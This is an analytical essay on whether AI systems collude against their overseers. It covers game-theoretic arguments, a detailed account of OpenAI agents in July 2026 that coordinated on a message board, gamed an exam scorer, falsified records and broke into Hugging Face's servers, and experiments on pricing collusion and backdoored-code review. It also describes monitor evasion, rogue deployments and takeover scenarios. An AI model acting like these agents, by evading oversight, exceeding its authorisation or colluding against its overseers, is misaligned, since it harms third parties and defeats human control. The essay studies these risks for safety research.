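Yudkowsky conceded that he had no formal proof and that some possible sets of 20 superintelligences would include a defector. He doubted that developers could find such a set using current training methods before a catastrophe. He found it more plausible that fairly weak systems could be kept from cooperating, but asked what people would do with them before somebody built stronger ones, perhaps six months later.

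Drexler proposed using advanced AI systems to design and build defences. Systems with a narrow focus could still excel at engineering, strategic planning and simulated attacks, and the defenders would move first. Once these defences were in place, stronger systems could plan anything, "but with limited effect". This would work only if the systems used to build the defences don't collude, the defences are technically possible, and people finish them in time.

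Drexler's argument seems to me a strong case for more research. An approach can be worth studying without a guarantee of success, and nobody has shown that collusion is inevitable. But a developer who wants to rely on a particular panel needs evidence that this panel is safe, and the existence of some safe arrangement doesn't provide it.

### Do AI systems with different goals have a reason to cooperate?

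In a constant-sum game, the players' payoffs always add up to the same total, so one player can gain only what another loses. Two players in such a game gain nothing by working together. One participant in the 2022 discussion argued that AI systems with different long-term goals are in this position, because each wants to remake the universe in its own way and only one can.

Another participant replied that this leaves out the possibility that people shut both systems down, and Yudkowsky endorsed the reply. In the table below, control of the future is worth 1 to whichever system gets it. The middle column covers two systems with unrelated goals, each indifferent between the other's victory and its own shutdown. The last column covers systems with directly opposed goals, so each dislikes the other's victory as much as it values its own.

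| Outcome | Unrelated goals (A, B) | Opposed goals (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| A gains control | 1, 0 | 1, −1 |
| B gains control | 0, 1 | −1, 1 |
| They take over together, then toss a coin for control | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |
| People shut both down | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

When two AI systems have unrelated goals, their payoffs add up to 1 if either gains control and 0 if people shut both down. The game is therefore not constant-sum, and both systems prefer a joint takeover to shutdown. When their goals are opposed, their payoffs always add up to 0, and neither system gains anything from a joint takeover. Yudkowsky accepts that two systems with exactly opposite goals might betray each other, but doubts that anyone could build them with current methods.

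The first participant answered that somebody always ends up in control and that people are a third contender, so one AI might side with people against the other as easily as the two AIs might side against people. This is a fair point about alliances, but it doesn't defend the constant-sum claim, because the two AIs have a shared interest in preventing shutdown as long as people can shut both systems down.

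A shared interest still isn't enough for a takeover, because each system may have a better option. Suppose a joint attempt by two systems, A and B, works half the time, so joining is worth 0.25 to each if both join. A system that joins alone fails and gets 0. A system that reports the plot keeps running, with resources worth 0.1 to it. This is a stag hunt. If A thinks B will join with probability $q$, joining is worth $0.25q$ to A, so A should join only if $q$ is above 0.4.

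A should join if it is 90% sure of a single partner. But if it needs 19 partners, and each independently has a 90% chance of joining, the chance that all of them join is only 13.5%. A should then report the plot, even if a share in the larger conspiracy is still worth 0.25, which is a generous assumption. Drexler's conditions lower $q$ by making each system doubt the others, whereas Yudkowsky expects superintelligent systems to predict each other so well that $q$ is close to 1.

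The result also depends on what people can offer. A system with modest wants may well settle for 0.1. But if a system wants the whole universe for its own purposes, anything people could offer might be worth a millionth of that or less. At a millionth, the threshold for $q$ falls to one in 250,000, and 19 unreliable partners would be plenty. The system also has to believe that people will keep their promise.

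Fear of betrayal can also discourage AI systems from colluding. The economist James Miller describes a podcast in which Robin Hanson, also an economist, asks how a coalition that forms to seize others' resources can assure its members that they won't be next. For example, people who agreed to kill everyone over 80 and divide their property could promise to do it only once, but nobody would have much reason to believe them. If AI systems have the same problem, they may prefer to leave everyone's property rights alone, including those of humans.

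This should matter most to the weaker members. In the example, a system that expects only a 5% chance of winning the fight after a takeover values joining at 0.025, so it should report the plot even if it is certain its partner will join. But better predictions could solve the problem for the plotters if they let each system verify that the others will keep their word.

AI systems might also fail to unite because some of them have goals that overlap with human interests. A commenter on *a common sense argument for mutually misaligned agis* expects these partly aligned systems to form a natural coalition, and the misaligned ones to form a rival coalition in response. If so, a single partly aligned system could spoil a plot that needs every system to take part, but not one that needs only a majority.

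Rivalry could protect people even if none of the systems care about them. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, Thompson (2025) uses a simple model to argue that competition restrains a greedy superintelligence when people can escape to a rival. If the rivals colluded, people would lose that escape. Thompson argues that even a monopolist would not take everything, because it would have a stake in what people produce. But that protection could disappear once machines can do the same work more cheaply.

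### Many systems or only two

David A. Dalrymple (davidad) takes a position between Drexler's and Yudkowsky's. He wrote the Open Agency Architecture, a plan for getting useful work from powerful AI without having to trust it. In *All of davidad's Comments + Replies*, he is convinced by Drexler's argument that developers could make collusion very unlikely, but thinks that doing so takes careful design and large ensembles. For an unconstrained two-player game, he agrees with Yudkowsky and expects the probability of collusion to approach 1 as capabilities grow.

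His example of a two-player game is AI safety via debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. The payoffs within the debate are constant-sum, since one side wins and the other loses. But if both debaters care about what happens afterwards, they can still gain by misleading the judge together.

A debate also lacks several of the conditions on Drexler's list. Each debater needs only one partner to collude, sees everything that partner says, and may have many turns to signal, with no third system to object. A developer could add critics or restrict what the debaters can say, and Dalrymple's pessimism applies only to debate without such constraints.

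Davidad also proposes giving AI systems jobs in which collusion would achieve less. People would first approve a formal model of the relevant part of the world and a precise specification of what must not happen. AI systems would then search for a plan and for a proof that the plan meets the specification. Good guesses would make the search faster, but an ordinary program would check the proof by fixed rules, so the AI systems couldn't collude with the checker or get an invalid proof accepted.

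This avoids having to trust a panel of AI judges, but it moves much of the risk to the model and the specification. If the model leaves out a way of causing harm, a valid proof won't rule that harm out. Davidad himself has given the whole plan about a 30% chance of working in time.

### Copies of one model

Copies of one model have the same training and often the same goals, so they may not need to negotiate in order to collude. Suppose one copy writes a deceptive plan and another has to criticise it. The critic can work out which response would have served its goals if it had written the plan. If both copies reason this way and both have the plan's success as a goal, the critic approves the plan without receiving a message.

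Using copies also removes the benefit of large numbers. In the takeover example, the chance that 19 independent partners would all join was 13.5%. If the 19 are copies that always make the same choice, the chance is 90%, the same as for one partner. A developer who replaces 20 different critics with 20 copies of one critic may save money but lose most of the protection.

Drexler accepts that copies will "collude" in the trivial sense of giving the same answer to the same question, and that they might also give different answers that support each other's deceptions. He says that for some purposes a developer should count any number of copies as a single source of information. Developers therefore can't rely on copies to check each other, but copies could still do other work that different systems could check.

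Some of his conditions work even when the systems are copies of one another. Despite their identical training, one copy doesn't automatically know what another has learned since they started running. If a plot depends on a new password, or on which of 1,000 files contains a flaw, the copies still have to share that information. Restricting their communication can stop this kind of plot, but not one in which the critic recognises the flaw without being told.

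Because a model is easy to copy, an auditor can also save its state at one moment and rerun it offline many times, changing one detail each time, such as whose work a plan appears to be. A deceptive system would have to keep up the deception in every run, with no way to tell which one counted.

The DeepMind study showed that copies don't always behave alike. But more capable copies may behave more consistently, especially if developers train them to keep the same values whatever their instructions.

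### Premises that current systems put to the test

Recent events are evidence against the idea that developers will naturally arrange Drexler's conditions. OpenAI's agents communicated through the German wiki in June 2026 and through an unsanctioned message board in July. These incidents show that a leading developer failed to maintain the conditions. They don't show that the conditions fail to prevent collusion, because Drexler was writing about question-answering systems with tightly controlled inputs, and these agents had tools and internet access.

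Commercial incentives also work against some of the conditions that make collusion harder. Customers want agents that remember earlier work and can finish long tasks, but these agents lose the advantage of one-off decisions. Because training is expensive, developers have a reason to run many copies of a few models. A developer can still build a separate panel of varied critics without memory, but may have to pay extra for it.

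The overlapping errors of Kohli's nine judges showed that variety among models is harder to achieve than Drexler's argument suggests. But models that make the same mistakes needn't have the same goals. Drexler's argument depends more on whether differently trained models would agree to deceive their overseers, which is a separate question.

Yudkowsky's argument depends on abilities that researchers can start to measure. They could ask one model to predict what a differently trained model will do in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, and compare its accuracy with the 71% threshold. They could then tell the second model how accurate the predictions are and see whether it cooperates more. If both accuracy and cooperation rose with capability, even between very different models, Drexler's reliance on variety would look much weaker. But this test would not show whether much more capable systems could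 predict each other in secret, or whether they would want to take control.

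## What happened when OpenAI's agents worked together in July 2026?

Drexler and Yudkowsky were arguing about systems that nobody had built, but in July 2026 researchers got a real case to study. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents a cybersecurity exam and intended each to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to write to each other and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

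Two accounts came out on August 26. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises the company's own investigation. Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, wrote the independent account with Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR, which evaluates AI models.

### Message boards before July

OpenAI's agents had been leaving each other notes since May. On May 12, during a training run, an agent needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. It reasoned that another agent might have the file, and left a note asking for it in a shared service that agents used to install software. Other agents found such notes and added their own. By May 26, agents had used the same service to reach the internet, partly by using tips from the notes.

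OpenAI thinks its own training led agents to collaborate without authorisation. It teaches its frontier models to delegate work to other agents through an official collaboration tool, and some agents began collaborating on tasks where they didn't have the tool. Training then reinforced this behaviour. In one training run that contributed to the model behind the July attack, the overall rate of unauthorised messages stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply.

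People at OpenAI saw parts of this as it happened. One team noticed an agent using the message board in late May. On June 27, a security alert led staff to agents using the board during the same exam, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. On July 4, the agents' traffic knocked out the service. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to wipe the board, and restarted its cybersecurity exams on July 7. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the outage didn't realise that the agents had a message board or how much it mattered.

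The July agents therefore had to find each other again. They had a head start because OpenAI had trained their model during the weeks when the earlier board existed.

### An exam with impossible questions

The exam, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program and a known flaw in it. The agent has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called the flag. The exam's makers estimate that the flaw doesn't lead to the flag in 30–40% of the tasks, which they didn't intend.

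None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 22% of the exam but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one:

$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47.$$

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with some of its usual safeguards turned off. OpenAI found that the agents rarely gave up, and that those allowed to reason more were more likely to end up on the board. Many of them had days to spend on an impossible task.

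### Five days on the board

On the evening of July 8, an agent that later called itself PHASEONE10841 concluded that its task was impossible. It had noticed other agents using the same service, so it left a message there asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board", one agent wrote in its reasoning.

Within an hour of the first message, an agent suggested a way to work out the flag for any task without attacking the program. Another agent, whose task was solvable, had confirmed within four hours that the method worked.

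OpenAI's automated scorer checked only the flag, so any of the agents could have stopped there, submitted its flag and passed. But they had read the public paper on ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would also check the record of their work and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had already seen its flag, because they expected the scorer to detect this. For the next several days, agents that already had the right answer tried to get past this nonexistent check.

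Dozens or hundreds of agents worked on each of the larger projects. They tried to swap the impossible programs for solvable ones and to learn how the scorer worked. Agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. The investigators found small test falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they studied.

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. The agents were looking for private data there that might show how the scorer worked. On July 10, an agent called 38148c found valid Hugging Face credentials left exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. Early the next morning, the same agent found a way to get private files from Hugging Face's servers. After another agent confirmed that the method worked, hundreds stopped what they were doing and joined in.

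That afternoon, an agent called JAN183411 ran its own commands on Hugging Face's servers and soon became one of the attack's main coordinators. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined it. By OpenAI's count, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. In less than 13 hours, they went from controlling one process on one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers.

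At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment. The investigators identified eleven main coordinators of the attack, all of which were gone by early that day. Nobody has explained why the agents stopped. The investigators suspect that some outside process killed them, but OpenAI hadn't yet noticed the attack. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13.

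Agents then turned to OpenAI's own systems. On July 19, agents running a different unreleased model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to the shared service. They then took control of a research cluster. An alert that day started an investigation, and on July 20 OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in that Hugging Face had announced four days earlier.

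### How the agents organised

The agents chose their own names, often based on their tasks, and mostly kept them, so others could message them and remember what they had done. Most of their messages weren't orders. From July 7 to 13, Greenblatt and the METR staff counted about 37,400 messages that shared information or ideas, 19,300 that asked for something, and only 3,800 that were mainly about coordination.

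New conventions spread by imitation. On July 9, one agent set up a personal mailbox, but nobody wrote to it. The next day, another agent set one up because the main board had become so crowded. It told others how to use its mailbox, and this time the practice spread. On July 13, after one agent had accidentally posted under another's name and triggered an action nobody wanted, agents began signing important messages cryptographically. At least 19 of them posted signing keys, though at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

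The agents also had rules for sharing resources, which could have owners. An agent could use HOLD to tell others to leave something alone, or STOP to tell them to stop what they were doing. It could also post a risky plan and wait for a GO or a VETO. In one case, a shared file disappeared and its owner didn't respond. A teammate had a backup, but only the owner was supposed to make changes. The teammate looked up how long an earlier agent had waited in a similar case, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later thanked the teammate.

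Other agents followed the rules only in form. One announced a high-stakes plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and then went ahead. A different agent complained that one of the others was ignoring its requests to pause and blocking everyone else's work.

The most influential organiser joined about ten hours after the board began and took over PHASEONE10841's research. While it was active, it sent roughly 10% of all assignments on the board. Its share was closer to 20% on July 9 and fell to about 5% by July 11, as other coordinators became more active. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that traced back to this organiser. Because the sample is small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 48%.

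The agents formed a real but loose hierarchy. About 90% of assignments came from other agents, and the top organiser played only a minor part in the attack on Hugging Face. Shutting down the top organiser would probably have slowed the group without stopping it.

The rules sometimes restrained the agents. One agent gained access to an email account and considered asking the owner of a private dataset for access. It sought the board's consent, but 38148c, the agent that had posted the exposed credentials, vetoed the email as social engineering, and the first agent dropped the idea. In another case, the rules overrode an agent's caution. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems because its user hadn't asked for that. It went ahead after another agent posted a GO with a six-minute deadline.

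### Agents that risked their own tasks

An agent stops running when it submits its work, so it can't see what the scorer does next. An agent called 49903 realised that a submission could be made to send information about the scorer to the board, where other agents could read it. The submitting agent would learn nothing itself, and a mistake could make it fail its task.

Agents that had nearly used up their budgets tried it first. The top organiser later put other agents in charge of finding more volunteers. On July 11, after several agents had helped prepare, one volunteer's submission revealed the start of the command that ran the scorer.

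Another project needed agents to take down the program they were supposed to attack, in the hope that a solvable version would replace it. If no replacement appeared, an agent that had taken the program down would almost certainly fail. One agent agreed to try, then asked for a two-hour delay. A second agent pressed it to keep its promise, arguing that the first agent was already poisoned and that the result could save hundreds of others. The first agent appears to have gone through with it.

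Some experiments went badly. Agent 53927 agreed to run a test that might crash it and promised to report back, but it never did. Within ten minutes, other agents were warning everyone not to repeat the test.

Not every agent took the risk. By the end of its run, 49903 had prepared a more ambitious version of its experiment, but it backed out. It put the risk of spoiling its submission at more than 10% and thought the others had little left to learn from the test. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*, Cotra says the agents' altruism was "not absolute". They would accept a loss only if it helped the others a lot.

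### What were the agents after?

The investigators had an AI model label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. The model based its labels on the agents' chains of thought, the reasoning they wrote out before acting. It could assign an agent more than one motive.

| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or getting access to it | 97 |
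| Finding a solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Getting shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Following an assignment or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program it had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

For about 60 of the 100, the main motive was to understand the scorer or get its code. This corrected the earlier story that the agents had broken in to steal the answers. Platformer admits in *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* that it had repeated that story. The investigators didn't have time to check the labels in detail, but with 97 out of 100, many labels could be wrong without changing the overall finding.

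Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One noted that attacking outside systems went beyond what it was supposed to do, then continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it." A few refused, including one that called the attack clearly unethical.

A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered telling a human, but none of them did. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't part of their task or that they had no way to do it, though none looked for a way. Others treated the message board as the authority to report to.

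If each of the 1,200 agents had independently had even a 1% chance of reporting, the chance of no reports would have been $0.99^{1200}$, or about six in a million. Either each agent's chance was well below 1%, or the agents' choices were strongly linked. A link is plausible because nearly all of them ran the same model with similar instructions. But in the DeepMind study, some copies of one model did protest. This difference may be partly because those copies had a channel for complaints, while OpenAI's agents had no obvious one.

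### How far can the evidence be trusted?

Greenblatt, Cotra and Wijk spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had a copy of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning. To see how much was missing, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript where each was written. They concluded that they had transcripts from the agents that wrote well over 95% of the relevant messages, and that these transcripts covered a bit over 90% of those agents' activity.

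The investigators couldn't read all of this themselves, as many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. They gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 worth of free credits from OpenAI. It made mistakes that they sometimes didn't catch for a while. It left a large amount of data out of one draft chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent description, and GPT-5.6 Sol didn't make clear that this was deceptive.

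GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. The investigators saw no sign that it was covering for the others, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed. The investigation itself therefore faced the problem that an AI checker may collude with the systems it checks.

OpenAI supplied the data and could redact anything that wasn't public. It allowed only thirty word-for-word extracts from the agents' reasoning, so the investigators had to paraphrase the rest. They say that, except where they noted otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions. METR took no payment. The investigators acknowledge that when making some decisions about wording and redactions, they considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in.

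The scope was also narrow. It covered events only up to July 13, six days before agents took control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. It excluded how the behaviour had developed in training and whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate. OpenAI had cut off access to the main model, so nobody could rerun the exam with, for example, only solvable tasks to see what changed.

Almost all the transcripts came from agents that had found the board. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, those agents were at most 6% of the total, and the investigation provides little evidence about the rest.

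The sequence of events and the rough numbers are well supported, because they come from logs and largely match OpenAI's account. Claims about the agents' motives and how well they coordinated are weaker, because they rely more on an AI model's summaries.

### How close did this come to a catastrophe?

Shortly after the report came out, Cotra gave her personal view in a post that Platformer quotes. She wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating that AI models were known for six months earlier. She had in mind a takeover that happens through the AI company itself.

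Cotra expects that within six months agents will be able to set up a rogue deployment, meaning a group of agents that keep running inside the company, in secret and without permission. Some readers thought she was predicting a takeover in that time, and she later expanded the post. In her scenario, a takeover would take longer. The hidden agents would sabotage the systems meant to find them, while the company went on supplying computing power and training stronger models. The agents would recruit those models, and could end up running the company as it handed more of its work to AI. By then, governments and armed forces might depend on the same AI systems.

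The 50% is better read as a judgement about how much worse the agents' behaviour had become in scale, ambition and cooperation. It isn't a probability, and nobody has a way to measure the distance to a takeover. The prediction about rogue deployments is more useful, because by the end of February 2027 there should be better evidence about whether agents can carry them out.

The route also depends on agents hiding from people, which the July agents hardly tried to do. They put their effort into fooling an automated scorer. Cotra thinks they could easily have been stealthier if they had been trying to fool human investigators. That is plausible, since OpenAI didn't discover the attack until July 19 even though the agents did little to hide it. But the incident didn't test whether agents could keep a secret for months from people who are looking for it, which is harder.

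In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, worries that within 6–12 months, a swarm of agents as misaligned as OpenAI's but more capable could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He says this could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The essay came out in September 2026, so 6–12 months later is March to September 2027.

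Amodei describes what such a swarm could do if a developer released it, without predicting whether any developer would. He runs Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, and was arguing for slower development across the industry, so he had reasons to stress the danger, but he also wrote that similar, less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic. His description of the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective" goes further than the evidence, since agents backed out of experiments, ignored each other's requests and in a few cases refused to take part.

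The opposing view is that the agents were only pursuing a score. Rao's *Walter Mitty Effects in AI Incident* describes a dispute between people who see the birth of a machine civilisation and security sceptics who see badly isolated software, exposed credentials and a careless test. Much of the argument was about an essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, which called the groups of agents "civilizations". The Korea Times' *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* (2026) notes that neither official report uses that word. Critics also complained that such language shifts responsibility away from the people in charge, according to Gizmodo's *Podcaster’s Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate*.

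OpenAI's explanation is close to the sceptics'. It describes an "outlier scenario" that combined impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their goals. OpenAI later found that the rate at which a model compromises outside infrastructure during this exam could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model runs with the instructions and software used for OpenAI's products. This result is preliminary and comes from the company with the most to gain from it, but it suggests that much of the behaviour depended on the setting. OpenAI still called the incident a "warning shot".

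The sceptics seem to be right about the motive. When the top organiser found no link between Hugging Face and the exam, it appeared to lose interest in the attack. A group that wanted power for its own sake would have had good reason to keep that access. But 66 of the 100 agents sought infrastructure or credentials for general use, and some were building shared capabilities without knowing exactly what they would need them for.

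But a harmless motive doesn't make the agents safe. They broke into another company's servers to pass an exam, and more capable agents could do far more damage for an equally trivial reason. Amodei's forecast doesn't require a more ambitious motive, but Cotra's route to a takeover requires agents to have an aim that lasts beyond their own tasks and a reason to hide from people.

Fixing the exam wouldn't remove the risk either. Cotra told the Dwarkesh Podcast that an OpenAI agent on a biology task also broke out of its sandbox when it lacked a tool it needed. She thinks the impossible tasks mattered more than the subject of the exam, and developers can't ensure that every task an agent gets is possible.

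### What did cooperation add?

Greenblatt and the METR staff believe that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. The experiments on the scorer are the clearest example, since an agent that has stopped running can't read its own results. But Greenblatt and the staff also say it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them. Nobody has made the obvious comparison by running the same exam with the same agents but no message board.

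The break-in depended less on cooperation. One agent found the credentials and the first way into Hugging Face's servers, so a single agent might have managed that much. But it was searching for credentials because others on the board had asked for them. Without the board, there might have been one intruder instead of 700, and whatever it learned would probably have been lost when its run ended. Instead, the share of agents on the board that were taking part rose from about 20% to more than 90% within hours. Cooperation may have made the attack more likely, but its clearest effect was to make the attack much bigger.

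Working together also affected what agents were willing to do. An agent in a group can be told by another to go ahead, or can reason that its peers are already doing the same. OpenAI lists adopting other agents' goals as one of four patterns behind the incident, alongside cheating, persisting at seemingly impossible tasks and communicating without authorisation.

Cooperation also spread the mistaken belief that the scorer would read the agents' records, which nearly all of them came to hold. The mistake was hard to correct because an agent that submitted the flag would have stopped running before it could report that it had passed. According to OpenAI, the whole effort did not improve the agents' scores. A lone agent that had worked out the flag without reading the paper could have passed on the first evening.

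### Was it collusion?

The incident was collusion under the definition that Rose and colleagues use, because the agents exchanged messages and then took actions that OpenAI and Hugging Face both regard as harmful.

The definition based on utility fits less well, because it requires every member of the group to gain. Nobody's score improved, and some volunteers crashed their own runs. The definition fits better if gains are judged by what the agents expected when they joined. Most hoped to learn something that would help them pass. That would have come at the expense of OpenAI, which wanted an honest measurement, and Hugging Face, which wanted to keep its data private. Agents that expected nothing for themselves would count only if the others' success was part of their own utility.

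The agents may also have misunderstood whom they were supposed to obey. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the company had trained agents to collaborate in some cases, so they may have treated assignments from the board as legitimate. That could excuse an agent for helping another with its task, but it is a poor excuse for the attack, since several agents wrote that their user hadn't authorised it. The exam was also supposed to measure what each agent could do alone, so sharing answers was already collusion against OpenAI, as it would be among students.

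The agents colluded explicitly, in written messages and in reasoning that discussed the plan. OpenAI has software that monitors its models' reasoning, but it wasn't running during this exam. The company says the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems.

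## What do experiments show about when AI agents collude?

The July 2026 incident happened once, at one company, and nobody has reproduced it. In an experiment, researchers can run the same situation many times and change one condition at a time. Economists have done this longest with pricing, where programs set prices for competing sellers and collusion shows up as prices above the competitive level. Newer experiments, closer to AI safety, test agents that review each other's work, agents that share a task while some have a secret incentive, and models told to do something that would shut another model down.

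### Pricing programs that taught themselves

In 2020, the economists Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello let two simple programs compete in a simulated market. Each program set the price of one product, which cost 1 to make. The products were similar but not identical, so the cheaper seller gained some customers but not all of them. Lee (2026) calculates in *Who Leads and Who Collects* that two competing sellers in this market would each charge about 1.47, while a monopolist that owned both products would charge about 1.93.

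The programs couldn't send messages, and nobody told them to cooperate. They used Q-learning, a form of trial and error. Each program keeps a table of estimates, $Q(s,p)$, of the long-run profit from charging price $p$ in situation $s$, where the situation is the pair of prices from the last round. A round has three steps:

1. The program usually picks the price with the highest estimate for the current situation. Now and then it tries a random price instead, and it does this less and less as time goes on.
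2. It earns a profit $\pi$ and finds itself in a new situation $s'$.
3. It moves its old estimate part of the way, by a fraction $\alpha$, towards what it has just learned:

$$Q(s,p) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,p) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{p'} Q(s',p')\right].$$

The discount factor $\delta$ is the same as in the repeated games earlier, and the last term is the program's highest estimate for the new situation. That term makes collusion possible. Cutting the price raises profit this round, but if the other program tends to respond with its own cut, the next situation is worse and the estimate for cutting falls. After enough rounds, a high price can have the higher estimate for both programs. In the 2020 experiment, the programs learned to punish a price cut and then return to the high price, although nobody had programmed them to punish.

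Economists still dispute what this means. Lee's review of the debate cites two papers, from 2022 and 2023, that found programs can end up at high prices simply because they stop experimenting too early. A program that has rarely tried undercutting its rivals may never learn that doing so is profitable.

Most other learning methods don't seem to behave this way. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, ran every pairing of seven standard methods ten times, for ten million rounds each. One of the seven, UCB, often kept prices high. Of the 21 pairings without it, 20 ended at competitive prices. These results suggest that the 2020 result depends on the method and the market. They aren't a failed replication of it, because the seven methods didn't include Q-learning and the products were identical, which makes undercutting more profitable.

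Some evidence also comes from real markets. Lee cites a study of German petrol stations, which found that margins rose after both stations in a local pair adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. This pattern is consistent with collusion, although the software's methods aren't public.

### Language models as sellers

Q-learning needs a long and costly training period, so many people doubted that businesses would use it to set prices. Language models don't have this problem. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 agents in the 2020 market for 300 rounds. Each agent saw the last 100 rounds of prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for its next turn. The researchers told each agent to maximise long-run profit and didn't tell it that its competitor was a computer.

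One experiment compared two versions of the instructions given to AI pricing agents, with 21 runs of each. One version repeated that the agent shouldn't do anything to undermine profitability. The other pointed out that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more. Prices rose above the competitive level with both, but the first version led to much higher prices and to profits near the monopoly level. Agents given the first version could also state that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales when asked, so a difference in knowledge can't explain the result. The wording seems to have changed what the agents focused on.

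Fish and colleagues also tested whether the agents' written plans affected their prices. They rewound runs to an early round, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let the agent continue. It then charged substantially more, so the concern about price wars in the agents' notes was at least partly responsible for their higher prices.

Later experiments show that language models can keep prices high, but not that they generally do. Fish and colleagues report similar results with GPT-5.2 in the August 2026 version of their paper. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026), two DeepSeek-R1 agents with long time horizons charged 22% more than the competitive price, while two short-sighted ones charged close to it.

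Lee found large differences between models. In each run, four sellers using the same cheap model competed for 200 rounds, and each model had 20 runs. Lee measured collusion by average profit, on a scale where 0 is the competitive level and 1 is the monopoly level. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.79, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 0.72 and a DeepSeek model 0.24. GPT-5 nano scored −0.15, but its sellers' prices mostly drifted so far above the monopoly level that customers stopped buying, so the low score doesn't indicate hard competition.

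The same model can also behave differently in different software. Bichler and colleagues found that agents kept prices high when they saw every past price and chose a new one each round. When agents saw only summaries and set a range of prices for 25 or 50 rounds at a time, prices fell towards the competitive level.

It is less clear what keeps the prices high. Fish and colleagues found that their agents responded to a rival's price cut with cuts of their own, as the theory of repeated games predicts. In Lee's markets, the Claude and Gemini agents responded this way about half the time in the first 30 rounds, but only about one time in five after that. A seller that cut its price to 1.50 while the other three charged the monopoly price would have raised its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 a round. If the others had then competed, its profit would have fallen to 0.08, and the cut would have been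 worthwhile only for a discount factor $\delta$ below about 0.54. Since the others usually didn't respond, the cut could have been worthwhile at any $\delta$. The high prices may therefore be due more to shared habit than to a cartel that punishes price cuts, and a seller willing to undercut the others could bring them down.

### Agents that check each other's work

For AI safety, the more important question is whether agents collude against an overseer. Za, Panos and colleagues tested this in *Studying Coordination and Collusion in Multi-Agent LLM Code Reviews*. Agents wrote code and chose other agents to review it, with an incentive to get code containing a hidden backdoor past review. The simulation had 10 rounds and used 90 random starting points. Six of seven models acted on the incentive and submitted impaired code in 35–76% of attempts, while GPT-5 did so in at most 10%.

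The evidence of collusion is that models from the GPT, Gemini and Claude families chose fellow saboteurs as reviewers 29–38% of the time, compared with 20% if they had chosen at random. The preference was moderate, and most of their requests still went to honest reviewers. Submitting bad code isn't itself collusion, because an agent can do it alone.

In Cahyono (2026), *Sticky Collusion*, two agents checked each other's verdicts on whether a piece of code had a bug. The rules allowed an agent to accept a verdict only if it had seen the complete record of the other's work. But the records were thousands of characters long and the agents could send only 200 characters at a time, so they could follow the rules only by rejecting every verdict. They earned points for correctly judging whether the other's work was right, which usually meant accepting it. Cahyono counted an episode as collusive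 if both agents accepted.

Cahyono saved 15 pairs per model after each pair had colluded twice, then restarted them with one thing changed. The study had 1,325 runs. The table shows how often both agents accepted.

| Condition | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never rewarded | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, and agents know it | 56% | 100% | 97% |
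| Reward continues, with an unexplained penalty for accepting | 66% | 100% | 98% |
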